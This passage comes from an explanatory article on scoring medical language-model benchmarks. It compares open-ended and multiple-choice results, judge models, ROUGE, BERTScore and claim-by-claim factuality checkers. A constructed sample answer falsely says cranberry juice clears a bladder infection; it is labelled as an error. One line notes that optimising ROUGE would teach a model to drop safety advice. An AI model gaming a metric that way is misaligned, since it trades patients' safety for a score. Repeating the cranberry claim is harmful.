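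One reason for the smaller fall may be that "what is the diagnosis?" makes sense without a list of options, while many exam questions don't. The models and the scoring also differed. A program first tried to match the wording of the diagnosis to one of the options. When that failed, a judge model looked for an option with the same meaning, without being shown which one was correct. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions. They confirmed 46 of 67 ratings where the judge had found a match, and found a missed match in only 1 of 68 where it hadn't. The unconfirmed matches were mostly to related diagnoses. The judge accepted too many matches, so the true fall is probably larger than 20 points.

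The study also shows how much the scoring method matters. Fang and colleagues scored the same open-ended diagnoses from GPT-5-mini at 50.0% using text matching alone and at 75.9% when the judge handled the unmatched ones.

In this study, the four medically trained models fell by an average of about 17 points and the three general models by 23, when the published results are weighted by the number of cases in each set. MedGemma 27B lost about 15 points here, compared with 37.6 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. A general weakness of medical models is therefore unlikely to explain its larger loss in that test.

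Lasik and colleagues' Polish study changed closed questions, for example by replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" or by asking the model to list every true statement. These changes produced its headline result, in which the best model lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones, so that result doesn't measure the effect of removing the options. The study also includes open-ended questions, on which the 21 models averaged between 15.4% and 63.1%. The best model on these questions, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 75.1% on the full multiple-choice exams, but those contain many other questions, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure how much the options contribute.

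### Lost help or lost marks

The most obvious explanation for these results is that the options help a model find answers it couldn't produce by itself. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the models failed 49.1% of the questions without options and 31.4 percentage points fewer with them. If every answer the judge rejected was wrong, and the models always picked from the list any answer they could produce unaided, they would have to choose correctly on about 64% of the questions they couldn't answer alone. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and ruling out two of them before guessing gives 50%.

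*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the largest models scored above 50% on four-option medical questions when they saw only the options and not the question. Memory of the published questions could explain part of that score, but the options clearly carry information.

Fang and colleagues have more direct evidence. They told some models that clinicians had proposed two diagnoses, one right and one wrong, without saying how many clinicians favoured each. GPT-5-mini gave the right diagnosis in 82.9% of cases, compared with 72.9% with no suggestions. Med42-8B, a small medical model, rose from 46.2% to 66.1%. The models still answered in free text, and the scoring was the same. Some of the gain could come from the models copying wording that was easier to match, but recognising a correct diagnosis does seem easier than producing one.

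The other possibility is that the models lost marks for good answers. Many exam questions ask "which of the following", so the options help define the question. One MedQA question, for example, asks which step is most directly necessary for a heart muscle cell to relax. The correct option is that calcium ions leave the cell. Without the options, a model might reasonably answer that the cell pumps calcium back into its internal store. That answer is physiologically sound, but a judge that follows the answer key strictly could reject it.

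The bladder-infection question has the same problem. Suppose an exam question about the best treatment for the woman lists nitrofurantoin and three plainly worse options. The model picks nitrofurantoin and gets the mark. Without the options, the constructed answer would probably get it too, because its main recommendation matches the key, and it would not lose marks for the false sentence about cranberry juice. But an answer that recommended pivmecillinam, another first-line drug in the European guideline, would score zero.

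Lasik and colleagues had physicians grade open-ended answers that a judge model had also graded. When the two disagreed about an answer based on a valid alternative reading of the question, the physicians had usually accepted it and the judge had rejected it. The judge also tended to overlook errors in extra material. Overall, it accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the physicians accepted 220. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Scores could therefore fall further when the options are removed if physicians did the grading, even if they restored some marks that the judge had wrongly withheld.

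Better question writing can remove some of the ambiguity. Cocchieri and colleagues had a model rewrite each question so that it could be answered without the options, and dropped those it couldn't convert. They kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 in MedMCQA, which fits with Nananukul and Kejriwal's finding that accuracy fell furthest on MedMCQA. Cocchieri and colleagues also used a second judge to recheck answers that matched none of the options, in case they were correct. With these changes, smaller models often did better on the open-ended questions than on the multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what Nananukul and Kejriwal found.

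But ambiguous wording can't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Nearly all the MedQA questions survived the rewriting, and accuracy on MedQA still fell by 28.7 points in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. Their models saw the original wording, however, so ambiguity could still account for some of that drop.

A third possible cause of the fall, besides the missing options and the judge, is that the models wrote far less when the options were removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute the fall to the missing options because, they argue, the questions, models and settings were otherwise identical. But average output dropped from about 2,200 tokens per question to about 690. The three models whose scores fell most, both MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B, used about a tenth as many tokens as before, which leaves little room for working through a case. Freyer and colleagues found that turning off Kimi K2.5's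 reasoning took 9.5 points off its MedQA score even with the options present, which suggests that shorter reasoning could lower scores. It does not explain the whole fall, though, since Qwen 3.7 Plus kept about three-quarters of its tokens and still lost 28.9 points.

To separate these causes, researchers would first need to give the models the same room to reason in both conditions. They could then add a condition where the model sees the options but answers in its own words, and the same judge marks the answer. Any drop from the ordinary letter score to this one would come from using a judge. The larger drop from there to the condition without options could still come from either losing the help the options give or questions that are ambiguous without them. To tell these apart, physicians who hadn't seen the key would need to read the rejected answers and decide whether each correctly answered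 the question as worded. The answers they accepted would be correct answers that had been marked wrong, and most of the remaining drop would come from losing the options' help.

The last step requires no new model runs, because Nananukul and Kejriwal have published the answers and the verdicts, about 15,000 of which are rejections. By reading a random 400 of the rejected answers, physicians could estimate the share that was actually correct to within about five percentage points.

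## Comparing a free-text answer with a reference answer

When a question has no list of options, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a judge model for this. Older methods compare the two texts with a formula, which takes very little computation and gives the same score every time. Researchers still use them. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by models, averages seven such scores and also reports ratings from two judge models.

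### Exact match

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 if it isn't, usually after a script has standardized capitalization, punctuation and spacing. The constructed answer about the bladder infection scores 0, as would almost any answer written in full sentences.

Comparing an answer with a reference works when the question has one short answer. For the calculations in MedCalc-Bench, Warner and colleagues required an exact match for dates and for scores that add up points, but accepted the result of a formula if it was within 5% of the reference. If the reference is 60, any answer from 57 to 63 is counted as correct. Treatment recommendations have no obvious equivalent of this 5% margin.

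### Counting shared words

ROUGE, a family of scores that dates from 2004 and is best known for evaluating summaries, gives partial credit for shared words. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which is about finding errors in medical text, defines it with three formulas:

> recall = shared words / words in the reference
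>
> precision = shared words / words in the model's answer
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in both texts. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

The reference, "Nitrofurantoin for five days", has four words. The constructed answer has 50, counting each hyphenated word as one, and includes all four reference words. Recall is therefore 4/4, or 1. Precision is 4/50, or 0.08, and F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 1 / 1.08, or about 0.15.

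Here is how that compares with some shorter answers:

| Answer | Right treatment? | Exact match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constructed answer | Yes | 0 | 4/4 | 4/50 | 0.15 |
| "A five-day course of Macrobid" | Yes | 0 | 0/4 | 0/5 | 0 |
| "Nitrofurantoin should not be taken for five days" | No | 0 | 4/4 | 4/8 | 0.67 |
| "Nitrofurantoin for nine days" | No | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

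The two wrong answers score far higher than the two right ones. Recall measures only how many of the reference's words appear in the answer, so adding "not" doesn't lower it. Precision falls with every word that isn't in the reference, whether that word introduces an error, adds useful information or is only there for politeness.

The cranberry claim contributes little to the constructed answer's low F1. Deleting that seven-word sentence would raise F1 from 0.15 to 0.17, while deleting the twelve-word advice about fever and back pain would raise it to 0.19. Training a model to maximise this score would teach it to drop the safety advice.

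Other versions of ROUGE partly account for word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Neither helps much here. "Nitrofurantoin should not be taken for five days" still has perfect ROUGE-L recall. If the benchmark's author had followed the English guideline and written "Nitrofurantoin for three days", the constructed answer would get the same ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores as before, because its sentence about the other antibiotic contains "for three days".

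These are extreme cases, since the reference is so short. But *ReEvalMed* (2025) found similar problems with radiology reports, which are much longer. ROUGE-L and two related measures, BLEU and METEOR, often lowered the score for clinically harmless changes of style. ROUGE-L and METEOR also detected clinically important errors poorly.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. They point out that if the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

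BERTScore splits both texts into tokens. A language model such as BERT turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The word "cold" has different embeddings in "she has a cold" and "cold water". BERTScore compares every token of the answer with every token of the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

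Each reference token is then paired with the most similar token in the answer, and the average of those similarities is the recall. Precision is the same calculation starting from the answer's tokens. If the reference tokens have embeddings r₁ to rₘ and the answer tokens have embeddings a₁ to aₙ, then:

> recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)
>
> precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

F1 combines them as before.

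The answer "A five-day course of Macrobid" scored 0 on ROUGE-1. An embedding model can instead match each word in the reference answer to the most similar word in this one. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that the similarities are 0.80 for "nitrofurantoin" and "Macrobid", 0.70 for "for" and "of", 0.95 for "five" and "five", and 0.90 for "days" and "day". Recall is their average, about 0.84. This is a real improvement on word counting if the embedding model has learned that Macrobid and nitrofurantoin are related.

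Words with very different consequences can also have similar embeddings. "Five" and "nine", for example, appear in much the same kinds of sentence. In "Nitrofurantoin should not be taken for five days", all four reference words appear, so recall will again be high. The "not" can lower the score only by changing the embeddings of the words around it and by reducing precision, where it is one poorly matched word out of eight.

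Raw BERTScore values can also make a match look better than it is. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore values fall in a much narrower range. They suggest measuring a baseline, b, by scoring a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, then rescaling each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If unrelated sentences scored 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't change which system ranks higher.

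Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where it agreed with human ratings better than existing measures did. But a medical answer usually contains a good deal more information than its reference, while a translation should contain the same information. The reference can't be used to check which of the additions are true.

### The same score for opposite conclusions

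The clearest evidence of this weakness in medicine comes from *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), which had seven models each write conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies. The reference answer for each was the original researchers' published conclusion.

In one condition, the models got the abstracts of all the studies that the meta-analysis had pooled. In another, they got abstracts that a language model had rewritten to report the opposite findings while keeping each study's design and methods. In a closed-book condition, they worked from the title alone.

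| Condition | BERTScore F1, range over seven models | Judge models' score out of 5, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts | 0.835–0.855 | 2.55–3.16 |
| Abstracts with reversed findings | 0.840–0.845 | 0.98–1.19 |
| Closed-book, with step-by-step prompting | 0.830–0.850 | 1.77–2.90 |

BERTScore was practically the same in all three. For five of the seven models, conclusions drawn from reversed evidence scored slightly higher than those drawn from true evidence, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

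Three judge models compared each conclusion with the same reference, and their average score fell to about 1 out of 5, well below the closed-book scores. This makes it very unlikely that the tested models ignored the reversed abstracts and wrote sensible conclusions from memory, in which case BERTScore would have been right. The reversed conclusions presumably named the same drugs, diseases and outcomes as the true ones, and differed in the few words that said whether the treatment worked.

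BERTScore does carry some information about quality in other settings. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 automatic measures with medically trained annotators' counts of correct, invented and missing facts in clinical notes. On 400 short notes, the best measure, a blend that included ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, had a correlation of −0.71 with the rate of missing facts, where −1 would be perfect. The best correlation with the rate of invented facts was only −0.46, from a different measure. This makes sense, because a reference lists what should be in the text, so a formula can detect when a fact is missing.

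The best measure also changed with the data. On a set of 54 longer notes, plain ROUGE did better than most of the sophisticated alternatives. BERT-type models can process only 512 tokens at once, and 31% of the notes in the main collection were longer than that, as are some chatbot answers. Ben Abacha and colleagues therefore split long texts into overlapping pieces.

*MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical benchmarks, still computes ROUGE and BERTScore but treats them as secondary because of their "limited alignment with clinical judgment". That seems right. Averaging several such metrics, as *When Reasoning Hurts* does, evens out their individual quirks, but none of them checks whether a statement is true.

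### Asking whether the answer contains the reference

The simplest task for a judge model is to decide whether an answer contains the information in the reference answer. This handles most of the cases that the formulas score wrongly. For example, a competent judge model will accept "a five-day course of Macrobid" and reject "nitrofurantoin should not be taken for five days".

It will also mark the constructed answer as correct, despite the cranberry claim, because it has no instruction to look beyond the reference. It would let a much worse mistake through too: if the answer had said 1,000 mg twice a day, ten times the recommended dose, it would still contain the reference, which doesn't mention a dose. (ROUGE would not change either, since "100" and "1,000" are both one unmatched word.)

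Warner and colleagues wrote a more demanding prompt for the open questions in CareQA, a question set that Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, built from Spanish exams for health professionals. The judge has to give four separate true-or-false verdicts. Applied to the constructed answer, they would probably come out like this:

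| Verdict | When it is true | Constructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantically correct | The answer makes the same core claim as the reference, in any wording | True: it recommends nitrofurantoin |
| Matches details | It includes every detail needed to answer the question as the reference does | True: it gives five days |
| Substantive addition | It adds claims that could change whether the answer is correct, such as an approach inconsistent with the reference | True: it adds cranberry juice as a treatment |
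| Critical error | It states something clearly false, or gives unsafe advice | True: it says that cranberry juice will clear the infection |

The first two verdicts measure whether the answer is right, and the last measures whether it is free of serious mistakes. The constructed answer would get full marks on a benchmark that reports only the first two, but would fail one that also requires no critical error. Both results describe the answer reasonably, so reporting them separately is much better than combining them into one number.

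The "substantive addition" verdict is the hardest to apply consistently. The judge is prompted to ignore extra detail that supports the same core answer, so the 100 mg dose doesn't count. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is less clear, because it is a second treatment that isn't in the reference but is supported by the European guideline where resistance is low. Two careful graders could disagree on whether it counts, but the verdict here is true either way because of the cranberry claim.

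The "critical error" verdict depends partly on what the judge model learned in training. The prompt lets the judge compare the answer with "standard domain knowledge", but it supplies only the question, the reference and the answer. If the judge's training didn't cover the evidence on cranberry juice, the judge can't look it up. It may therefore miss errors in anything the answer adds to the reference, as the judge in the Polish exam study tended to do.

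None of the four verdicts reflects what the constructed answer leaves out. Under the prompt, missing information is not a critical error, and the "matches details" verdict covers only details in the reference. Since the reference doesn't mention allergies or kidney function, the answer isn't penalized for omitting them.

### What a reference answer can settle

A reference answer makes grading quick and lets graders apply the same standard to every model. It works well when a question has one answer that doesn't change, such as the name of a disease or the result of a calculation, but most questions about treatment have no such answer.

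A reference records one good answer when there may be several, as with the bladder infection. Benchmark authors can reduce this problem by writing more than one reference. MedExQA, for instance, has two expert explanations for each question, and Warner and colleagues tell their judge to accept reasoning that agrees with either.

References can also be incomplete. The physician who reviewed CareQA questions for Warner and colleagues picked out one about a diabetic patient with a fever and a painful, infected swelling near the anus. The recorded answer is surgical drainage, but the physician noted that the patient should also get antibiotics. A model that recommended both would give a better answer than the reference. Warner and colleagues allow for this in their prompt by telling the judge to assume that the reference is "correct but often incomplete", whereas scoring by word overlap would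 lower the model's score for the addition.

Reference answers also go out of date. PubHealthBench tests knowledge of UK public health guidance, using 687 government documents that its creators collected on 8 January 2025. If an agency has since revised one of those documents, a model that has learned the new advice will lose a mark, and a model with older training data will gain one. The benchmark's free-text version also gives the judge passages from the original guidance, which help it recognise correct answers in different wording but come from the same January 2025 documents.

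Warner and colleagues report that some newer models can correct poor reference answers when used as judges, which they call both a benefit and a problem. The correction helps a model that would have lost a mark unfairly. But the score then depends partly on what the judge treats as correct, so a tester who switches judges may get a different result from the same answers.

Better references would fix many of these faults, but they wouldn't make the cranberry claim easier to catch. Even a reference that listed every acceptable drug, dose and duration would give a grader no evidence about cranberry juice, because its author can't anticipate every false claim a model might add.

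## Checking an answer claim by claim for false or invented statements

To catch the cranberry claim, a checker has to examine everything the model wrote, including statements that no reference answer covers. The usual method is to split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, label each claim "supported" or "not supported", and report the share of claims that are supported. A language model normally does the splitting and labelling, because even a short answer can contain dozens of claims.

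### The formula and its assumptions

Most current versions descend from FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore used a smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short statement conveying one piece of information. The score for one answer is:

> factual precision = claims that the chosen source supports / all claims in the answer

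A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answered. Prompts it declined don't count.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The researchers also automated the method because human checking cost about $4 per biography. Those systems are long out of date, but the method and the idea of automating it are still in use.

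The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold for them, but the assumptions hold much less well for medical advice.

### Scoring the constructed answer

If each sentence of the constructed answer counts as one claim, four of the five hold and the score is 0.80. Only the cranberry sentence fails. But the drug, dose, frequency and duration in the nitrofurantoin sentence could each be wrong independently. Counting them separately gives eight claims, of which seven hold, and raises the score to 0.875.

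The answer is the same in both cases. The score rose because one true sentence now counts as four true claims, so the cranberry error is a smaller share of the total. A model can also raise its score by adding true details that nobody needs, such as the fact that nitrofurantoin is an antibiotic.

The formula also counts every error equally, however much it matters. Suppose the model had written that cranberry "may ease the symptoms", which is defensible, but had given the dose as 1,000 mg instead of 100 mg. One claim in eight would still be wrong, so the score would still be 0.875, although the woman would be taking ten times the recommended dose.

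### Counting missing facts as well

Precision covers only what the answer contains. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add a recall score for what it should have contained. Their software retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings, rescaled and combined, give the fact its weight:

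> recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts
>
> weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the facts

Suppose the documents for the bladder-infection question yield six facts: the drug, its dose and frequency, its duration, the warning about fever, the warning about kidney function, and the need to ask about allergies. The constructed answer covers four of them, so its recall is 0.67. If the judge gives the four covered facts a weight of 1 and the two missing ones 0.5, weighted recall is 4/5, or 0.80. If the judge reverses those weights, weighted recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The score therefore depends heavily on how important the judge rates each fact.

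*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a method that takes less work because the tester doesn't list the expected facts, since a complete list is usually impossible. Instead, the tester chooses K, the number of true claims a good answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. With K set to 10, the constructed answer has a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.78. This method doesn't check which true claims the answer makes, so any ten would give a recall of 1. Some researchers set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces, but Jafari and colleagues object that the target then depends on how the tested models behave.

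### Why medical answers split badly

Biographies consist mostly of plain statements, while medical replies are full of conditions, instructions, reassurance and guesses about what might be wrong. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows that FActScore's splitter, which was made for biographies, can distort medical replies. One sentence in the paper's data says that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. The splitter turned it into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two claims state as fact what the sentence gave only as a condition, and the third leaves the condition out.

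The last sentence of the constructed answer could cause the same problem. "She should be seen urgently if she develops fever or back pain" is sound advice. If the condition is dropped, the claim becomes "she should be seen urgently", which is wrong for a woman who has neither symptom, and a checker would mark the model down for advice it didn't give.

Some fragments can't be checked as written. "I spoke to your doctor" can't be confirmed from any medical text, and "take ibuprofen for your pain" is neither true nor false until someone rewrites it as a statement. Repetition is also a problem, because the same claim in two wordings counts twice.

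Huang and colleagues designed MedScore to fix these problems at the splitting stage. It gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one sentence at a time with the surrounding text, instructions that cover each kind of bad split, and eight worked examples. The model should return statements that make sense alone and keep their conditions, and leave out reassurance and anecdotes. Applied properly to the constructed answer, MedScore would keep the fever advice as a single claim ("A woman with a bladder infection should be seen urgently if she develops fever or back pain") and keep "where resistance is low" attached to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

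They tested it on 300 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, each with a reply from a verified doctor. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, rewrote the replies in plainer language, with instructions not to add any diagnoses or treatments. The rewritten replies read like a chatbot's answers, but their medical content comes from doctors.

FActScore split each answer into an average of 28.6 claims, MedScore into 13.6, and VeriScore, a 2024 method designed to keep only verifiable claims, into 3.9. VeriScore found no claims in 14.7% of the answers. Two annotators then read the claims from three of the answers and judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers is a tiny sample, but it shows a fairly clear trade-off. VeriScore produces few invalid claims because it skips most of the answer, while MedScore finds about three times as many valid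 claims but also produces some invalid ones.

Splitting answers into claims seems to go much better outside medicine. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, including biographies. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and another 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. This test was easier than the MedScore one, though, because the researchers didn't judge whether each claim was worth checking or whether a medical source could settle it.

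### One set of answers, scores from 32% to 95%

Huang and colleagues then checked the claims in four ways. Two models, GPT-4o and the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B, judged them without reference texts. A third, Mistral Small 3, judged them against the original doctor's reply, and then against the five most relevant passages from a medical library of PubMed abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles. The researchers had removed Wikipedia from the library because searches sometimes retrieved plots of medical dramas from it.

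| Evidence and checking model | FActScore's splitter | MedScore's splitter | VeriScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, from memory | 84.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Doctor's reply, read by Mistral Small 3 | 80.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Medical library, read by Mistral Small 3 | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

All twelve figures come from the same set of 300 answers, although VeriScore's leave out the 44 in which it found no claims. With GPT-4o as the checker, changing the splitter moves the score by 50 points. With MedScore's claims and Mistral Small 3 as the checker, changing the evidence from the doctor's reply to the library lowers the score by 30 points. Given the same claims, OpenBioLLM accepted 95% and GPT-4o accepted 70%. Huang and colleagues found that OpenBioLLM tended to approve claims that weren't valid in the first place.

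The annotators judged whether claims were checkable, not whether they were true, so the table doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth. The 93.4% measures how faithfully Llama rewrote the doctors' replies, and it is inflated even as a measure of that, because a sentence about what "your doctor" wanted counts as true if it agrees with the reply.

A second dataset, PUMA, gives more reason for doubt. It consists of answers that members of the public posted on Yahoo! Answers, and Huang and colleagues describe them as lower in quality. Yet with MedScore's splitter and GPT-4o as the checker, a sample of these answers scored 81.7%, 11 points higher than the answers rewritten from doctors' replies. The gap may arise because the rewritten replies contain more statements about the doctor, which GPT-4o tends to reject. These scores don't show that Yahoo! users give more accurate medical advice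 than doctors.

Huang and colleagues recommend reporting several scores from different splitters, sources and checking models. Papers should at least name the splitter, source and checking model used for each score. Otherwise, claim-level percentages from different papers are not worth comparing.

### Larger units and the particular patient

Another solution is to check larger units than the smallest possible claims. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, point out that a laboratory value means little without its reference range, and that in "A because B" both parts may be plausible while the link between them is wrong. They took 276 medical answers that other researchers had split into 5,755 claims, each with a physician's verdict of true or false, and regrouped the claims by hand into 2,524 "snippets". A snippet keeps together whatever a checker needs for one clinical judgment.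 A lone false claim among true ones stays separate so that it isn't hidden in a mostly correct group.

On three datasets, checking models detected false statements at least as well when they checked snippets as when they checked the smallest claims, and checking snippets took 24% to 73% fewer calls. In the constructed answer, the drug, dose, frequency and duration would probably form one snippet, which would bring the score back to 4 out of 5.

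Each snippet also has two labels, one for whether it is correct in general and one for whether it is correct for the patient in the question. The labels differ for 124 snippets (4.9%). For example, recommending nitrofurantoin is correct in general but wrong for a woman with badly reduced kidney function. The patient-specific label is harder to assign. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.47 for that label, compared with 0.66 for the general one.

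### When the answer cites nothing

A closed-book answer comes with no document to check it against, so whoever runs the test chooses the evidence, and that choice can decide whether a claim passes. The constructed answer's five-day course of nitrofurantoin passes under the European guideline but fails under NICE's, and that difference alone would lower the score from 7 out of 8 to 6 out of 8. A new edition of either guideline could change the score again.

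A harder problem is how to treat a claim when the checker finds nothing about it. Jafari and colleagues label claims that the evidence contradicts separately from claims that it doesn't support. Across their six models and three non-medical question sets, unsupported claims were always the largest group, and far fewer were contradicted. Many scoring systems put both kinds under one label. When GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM checked claims for MedScore, they were instructed to answer "False" if they couldn't verify a claim. When Mistral Small 3 used the medical library, it rejected true claims mainly because the search had found no relevant passage.

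Even the cranberry sentence would probably be labeled "not supported" on a three-label scale, because the European guideline panel found too little evidence to judge whether cranberry works. The sentence is still a serious error because it presents an unproven cure as fact.

For some medical claims, the evidence a checker wants doesn't exist. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit using ten abstracts of randomised trials per claim. In the final round, 20 of the 25 judgments were "No Relevant Abstracts". No trial had tested one of the claims, that grapefruit interferes with certain epilepsy drugs. The experts' chance-corrected agreement on whether the evidence supported the claims was only 0.12. These claims were vaguer than most chatbot answers, and a checker could use guidelines and textbooks as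 well as trials. But no ethical trial could test the advice to see a doctor urgently for fever and back pain, because it would mean leaving women with kidney infections untreated to see what happened.

Web search finds more errors but also raises many false alarms. For *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and had another model insert one clinical error into each. They then ran a simplified version of SAFE, a 2024 method that checks each claim by web search, on 380 pairs of original and altered answers. It extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and labelled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers.

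Nobody checked how many of those flags were actual mistakes by o3, and even a fairly accurate checker could produce a figure like that. If each answer has 20 claims and the checker wrongly rejects 4% of true ones, it will flag at least one claim in about 56% of fully accurate answers (1 − 0.96²⁰), assuming its mistakes are independent. Judging an answer by whether it has any flagged claims is therefore much less reliable than the checker's accuracy on single claims suggests.

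Farrow and colleagues also told a grading model to look specifically for invented evidence. It caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but it often labelled real studies as fabricated too, especially those published after its training data ended. This confuses "not found" with "false" and penalises a model for knowing about recent research.

Better searching makes automated checking somewhat more accurate. SAFE uses only the short extracts from search results, and Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that the supporting passage may be deeper in the page or in a table. Their checker opens web pages and PDFs. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims from answers about research papers.

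Checking models can also accept their sources too readily. When Ha and colleagues gave models reversed abstracts to summarise, no model rejected them. A checking model that accepts its sources as readily will approve a false claim whenever the search returns a page that repeats it.

### Tests that provoke or detect hallucinations

Some benchmarks try to provoke hallucinations. Med-HALT, from 2023, builds its questions from medical exams and PubMed abstracts. According to *Med-HEAL* (2026), it presents models with wrong answers and nonsensical medical questions, and a model fails if it goes along with them. Other parts test recall of the literature. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists one in which the model must give a paper's title from its PubMed number, and another in which it must give the link to a paper from its abstract. An invented title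 is clearly a hallucination, but these tasks are unlike the questions of someone who wants medical advice, for example about a bladder infection.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) uses 131 prompts that had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. An automated detector checked the replies of 15 newer models for hallucinations. The nine proprietary models hallucinated on 62.6% of the prompts on average and the six open ones on 72.5%. High rates are expected because the prompts were chosen for making earlier models fail. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often a typical user gets a false answer.

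In HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, the model must find and cite a source for every factual claim. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the model answers two follow-up questions after each one. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Without web search, the 15 model configurations hallucinated 72.7% to 95.7% of their medical claims. With search, the rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

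Those failure rates include true statements with the wrong citation. The closed-book figures therefore reflect both medical knowledge and memory for who published what, and models are probably worse at the second. If the constructed answer had credited its correct nitrofurantoin dose to a nonexistent paper, the claim would fail on HalluHard and pass on MedScore. HalluHard's stricter rule is the right one for a reader who wants to look up the source.

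*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that is shown a question and an answer can tell if the answer is hallucinated. It uses 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, with a false but similar answer to each question written by a model. A false answer counts as hard if it fooled all three screening models. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hard cases. That is not impressive, since a detector that called every answer hallucinated would score 0.67 if half of them were. When GPT-4o also received the relevant research passage, its F1 rose to 0.877, which is more evidence that checking from memory is the weak point. With the option to say "not sure", it reached 0.795 but gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers.

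MedHallu's definition of a hallucination covers more than false claims. Pandit and colleagues' example of an incomplete answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria", a true reply to the question of how penicillin treats strep throat. The largest category, misunderstanding the question, makes up 76% of the hallucinated answers, and its example is a correct statement about vitamin C that doesn't address what was asked. A claim-by-claim checker would find nothing wrong with either example. One small model that Pandit and colleagues analysed detected 76.6% of fabricated evidence but only 54% of incomplete answers.

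### A perfect score for a useless answer

If the model had answered the bladder-infection question with only "This is probably an uncomplicated bladder infection," it would have scored 100%, because the answer's single claim is true. The full answer scores at most 87.5%, even though it tells the woman what to take, how much, for how long and when to worry.

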